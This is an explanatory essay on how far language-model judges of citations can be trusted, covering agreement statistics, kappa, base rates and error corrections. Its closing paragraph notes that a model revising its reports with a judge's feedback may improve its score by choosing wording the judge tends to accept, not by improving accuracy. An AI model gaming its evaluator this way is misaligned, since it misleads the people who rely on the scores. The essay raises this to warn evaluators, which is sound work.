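The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The quantity 1 − a − r was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any error. Only the last method put the right model ahead, and its interval still missed the true value.

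Biology was an extreme case. In the reconstruction for ChatGPT as FActScore's judge, the same quantity is about 0.66, so corrections would be much more stable. But even on the mathematics questions, a milder case than biology, both the raw verdicts and the shared correction put Qwen 2.5 clearly ahead when the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. Subtracting a separately estimated error for each model gave a difference close to zero.

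The safest course is therefore to label a random sample from each system, but detecting small differences then takes many labels. With ChatGPT's error rates and the tuned method, measuring the gap between two systems to within three points would take about 1,100 labels per system. Researchers are looking for ways to use fewer. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of correction to rankings of many models, where earlier answers can determine which pair of models people compare next.

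## What agreement with human graders does and does not show

There is good evidence that language models agree with people about which answers are good, but much weaker support for inferring that they can check citations. Researchers who use models to check citations often rely on this inference, assuming that deciding whether a source supports a claim is the same kind of judgment as grading an answer. Onweller and colleagues reason roughly this way when they describe their work as extending model grading "from general text evaluation to the specific task of source attribution verification".

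### Agreement about good answers

The best-known evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). For MT-Bench, six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to mathematics, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. On Chatbot Arena, visitors asked two anonymous chatbots their own questions and voted for the better answer. The researchers then had models judge the same pairs.

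On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with each other. It picked the same winner as a human grader 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. Both figures exclude comparisons in which either grader declared a tie. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63% for the first part of each question.

The Chatbot Arena results also cover GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT:

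| Judge | Agreement with people, ties included | Agreement, ties left out | Comparisons remaining without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| Claude (first version) | 53% | 84% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |

GPT-3.5 agrees with human graders nearly as often as GPT-4 does when ties are excluded, but only because excluding them removes about half of the comparisons. Zheng and colleagues showed each pair of answers to the judge in both orders and recorded a tie if the winner changed, as GPT-3.5's choice often did. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in both orders only 46% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4, and usually favored whichever answer came first.

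Length also affected the judges' ratings. The researchers took 23 answers containing a list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for those far apart in quality. The 85% figure therefore depends partly on which chatbots were tested. It also combines accuracy, relevance and creativity, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 judges accuracy alone.

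A later study, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to checking facts. It tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers. Each model received a question, an answer and a reference answer known to be correct, and decided whether the two answers matched fully, partly or not at all. Three people graded every answer the same way, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801.

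To pass, a judge's scores needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Its kappa with the human graders also had to be no more than one standard deviation below theirs with each other. The researchers added the kappa test because correlation doesn't detect a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Half of the models passed. GPT-4o-mini failed with a kappa of 0.709, as did GPT-4o with 0.728, while several older open models did better than both. (The top-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B, was also one of the four models that had written the answers, which may have helped it.)

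Grading an answer against a reference answer resembles checking a citation because the judge compares a statement with a fixed text. But a reference answer is written to answer the question, so the judge doesn't have to find the relevant sentence on a long page or notice that a page on the right subject never makes the claim.

### Why it doesn't carry over to citations

Suppose two chatbots explain how to descale a kettle, one in clear steps and the other in a rambling answer. The clear answer cites the manufacturer's page but says to leave the vinegar in for 13 minutes, while the page says 30. Most people would still prefer the clear answer, and a judge that missed the error would agree with them. But if the task is to check the citation, the correct verdict is that the page doesn't support the 13-minute figure.

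A judge can miss a great many errors and still choose the better answer. Imagine one that notices each factual error with a probability of one half and prefers the answer in which it notices fewer:

| Errors in the two answers | Picks the better answer | Calls a tie | Picks the worse answer | Right when it picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| 2 and 3 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 73% |

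The last column is close to the range that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4. The match is partly coincidence, because real preferences depend on much more than errors. But this imaginary judge would accept half of all bad citations, and a reader couldn't tell that from its agreement figures.

In Chatbot Arena, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) agreed with 83% of human votes after ties were excluded. Yet with one prompt it accepted more than half of New Bing's unsupported answers, a leniency no one could have predicted from the Arena results.

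Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4. When it graded answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, so the answer it was grading apparently misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, it made the mistake in only three trials. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about the length of Norway's coastline.

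*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one wrong. GPT-4o was instructed to work out its own answer first, but it chose correctly in 57% of cases overall and in 51% of those that tested knowledge, barely better than guessing. A judge that agrees with people's preferences may still be poor at judging correctness, even when both tasks involve choosing between two answers.

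Agreement with human graders on answer quality is some evidence that a model can judge citations, since a model that couldn't follow two answers well enough to compare them would be hopeless at judging their citations. But this agreement doesn't measure how often the model misjudges citations, and anyone who publishes a score based on its verdicts needs that error rate.

### Judges tested on citations themselves

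Defenders of model grading can point to several teams that tested the judge on citations directly in 2026 and reported high agreement with human graders. Their results are much stronger evidence than MT-Bench, though how widely each result applies depends on the test's design.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. (A different team wrote *Verifying the Verifiers*.) It used GPT-4o-mini to judge 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. There were five classification tasks, and three people labelled 200 examples for each. The paper reports kappas from 0.788 to 0.879 in its text but from 0.796 to 0.862 in its table. Only one task concerns whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. The others sort questions by what the user wants, and sources by purpose, subject and type of publisher.

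On support, the kappa was 0.858, and GPT-4o-mini matched the majority human label 90.5% of the time. The same model failed the test in *Judge's Verdict*, where its average kappa with individual annotators was 0.709, compared with 0.839 here. The task, instructions and choice of examples must therefore matter a great deal.

*Verified Misguidance* gives its judge unusually explicit instructions, which define five labels and a procedure for choosing between them. They also tell the judge to go by the sentence's main claim and treat incidental details as secondary. If the annotators worked from the same definitions, the kappa shows that they and the judge applied one fairly lenient rule in the same way. A reader who rejects any sentence with an unsupported detail would agree with the judge less often.

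The researchers also drew extra examples of the rarer labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of the 200 examples | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source contains the claim | 50% | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The claim is stronger or broader than the source | 10% | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The source concludes the opposite | 10% | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The source has only loosely related content | 10% | 6.1% |
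| Fabricated | The claim isn't in the source | 20% | 24.5% |

A more even mix of labels lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. If the human labels had the same mix as the sample, chance agreement would be 0.5² + 3 × 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.32. With the mix found in all citations, it would be about 0.44. The same 90.5% agreement then gives:

sample: (0.905 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.86

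all citations: (0.905 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.83

The difference is small. The three middle labels are also probably the most difficult to tell apart, so including more of them may well have made the test harder. The sampling was sensible and doesn't explain the high kappa.

A high kappa doesn't show which labels should count as failures, though. Seo, Jeong and colleagues count only fabricated and misattributed citations as failures, and report a failure rate of 30.6%. Under the usual definition of support, a contradicted claim fails too. If every label except "supported" counts as a failure, the rate for the same verdicts is 38.8%.

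The test also has only about 20 examples for each of the ten models, too few to show whether the judge treats them all alike. A judge this accurate is unlikely to have produced the whole gap between the failure rates of GPT-5 (42.3%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.3%). But its errors could easily account for the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.1%).

Some of the larger gaps may come from how the researchers extracted the claims. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity models, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, while Anthropic and Google supply blocks of cited text. If a citation was meant for only the second sentence, an unsupported first sentence could still count against it. Annotators who label the same extracts can't detect this problem. The extraction method can't fully explain the gaps, since Perplexity had a lower failure rate than Google.

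The annotators were independent, according to the paper, but they may still have seen the judge's label, which can influence graders. When graders in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its judgment, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Graders in the TREC competition also agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first.

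### Short quotations and legal protocols

*Verifiable by Construction* shows what short sources can do for agreement. Its judge, whose kappas with two annotators were 0.86 and 0.81, sees only a clinical question, one claim and the quotations offered in support. A program has already confirmed that the quotations appear in the cited guideline. The annotators and the judge therefore have a few lines to compare, and none of them can overlook a sentence halfway down a long page. Agreement was much lower, at 69%, when researchers and a model judged whether sources fully supported claims from long research reports. (With only 70 examples per annotator, the kappas in the clinical study also have a margin of error of roughly 0.1.)

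Because the quotations are short, the kappas also apply to a narrower question, which is whether a reader can verify a claim from the quotation alone. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. Most of the failed claims did have support in the guideline, but the model had quoted too little of it, so 37.1% greatly understates the share of claims that the guidelines support.

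*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the AttributionBench team) evaluates citations in long Chinese legal reports, using 72 research tasks. It scores each citation on whether the authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the point it is cited for. Separate scores probably help graders agree, because two lawyers who would disagree over a single overall mark can still agree that a statute is real. But an agreement figure combining all three scores would be a poor guide to agreement on support, because graders can check existence mostly by looking up the law or case.

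Li, Xie and colleagues had people audit the judge's verdicts. They say the audit tests "consistency with the protocol, not agreement with objective legal truth". For instance, a genuine ruling that is missing from the databases may count as unverifiable. An auditor who follows the protocol will then agree with the judge, and both will be wrong about the ruling.

### What a published finding inherits from its judge

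Onweller and colleagues report no agreement figure for their evaluation of research agents, and they don't name their judge. They reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand, which is only four to seven per model if spread evenly, and they don't report how many they disagreed with. Reviewers who see the verdict first may also defer to it.

To see how much their support rates of 39% to 77% for commercial models depend on the judge, suppose it made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4-mini in the July 2026 comparison by Leung and colleagues. That judge accepted about 14% of unsupported claims and rejected about 18% of supported ones. Correcting the scores of the best and worst commercial models for these error rates gives:

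Claude Opus 4.5: (0.768 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139 − 0.183) = 0.93

GPT-5 Mini: (0.389 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139 − 0.183) = 0.37

On these assumptions, GPT-5 Mini's citations are as bad as reported, but Claude Opus 4.5's are rather good. The judge's real error rates could be quite different, and without human labels we can't tell which correction is right. The ranking would still hold if the judge made errors at the same rates on every model, but we don't know whether it does.

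Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two models could make before writing. As the limit rose from two to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the cited pages were relevant at every limit. The researchers conclude that models become overloaded with information and report it less accurately.

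That may be true, but the scoring rules could produce part of the decline. The judge checks each claim against one source at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages fails against both. Liu and colleagues would have accepted both citations if the pages together supported the sentence. A citation also applies to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Models that have read more pages may well combine more of them in a sentence or write more sentences between citations, and either would lower the score without any loss of accuracy.

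Human reviewers who applied the same rules would fail the same sentences, so even perfect agreement with the judge wouldn't rule this out. A better check would be to give people a sample of the failed sentences with all the sources cited for them. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% could be 11 out of only 14 citations.

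### Matching the test to the use

To test a judge, researchers should have annotators assess what the published score is supposed to measure, using the same rule for partial support and the same kind of text. If the judge reads an extract but the score is about the whole page, some annotators need to read the whole page. Annotators should choose their labels before they see the judge's.

The share of unsupported claims has to match as well. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. It is right 90% of the time on any set of claims, but its kappa and the reliability of its rejections vary widely:

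| Unsupported claims in the set | Kappa | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 32% |

A team that tests this judge on a balanced set will report a kappa of 0.80. An editor who then uses it on a careful writer's citations, of which 5% are bad, will find that two out of three warnings are false. The editor could work this out in advance if the team separately reported how often the judge misses bad citations and how often it flags good ones, provided citation errors are about as easy to spot in both sets.

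Which labels researchers need also depends on how they will use the verdicts. The two error rates matter most if they are checking single citations. To compare systems, they need annotators to label claims from each one.

Using a judge to improve a system is the most demanding case. Li, Xie and colleagues asked a model to revise its own legal reports using the judge's findings on each citation. The average citation score rose from 0.74 to 0.89, or to 0.81 when the model received only the findings on whether the citations existed. Removing citations that don't exist is a real improvement, and the judge can confirm it by looking them up. For faithfulness and support, the judge that scored the revised reports applied the same criteria as the feedback, so the model could also have gained by choosing wording that the judge tends to accept. Distinguishing those gains from real improvements requires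 new human labels on the revised reports, because an audit of the original reports can't show how the judge handles text written to satisfy it.
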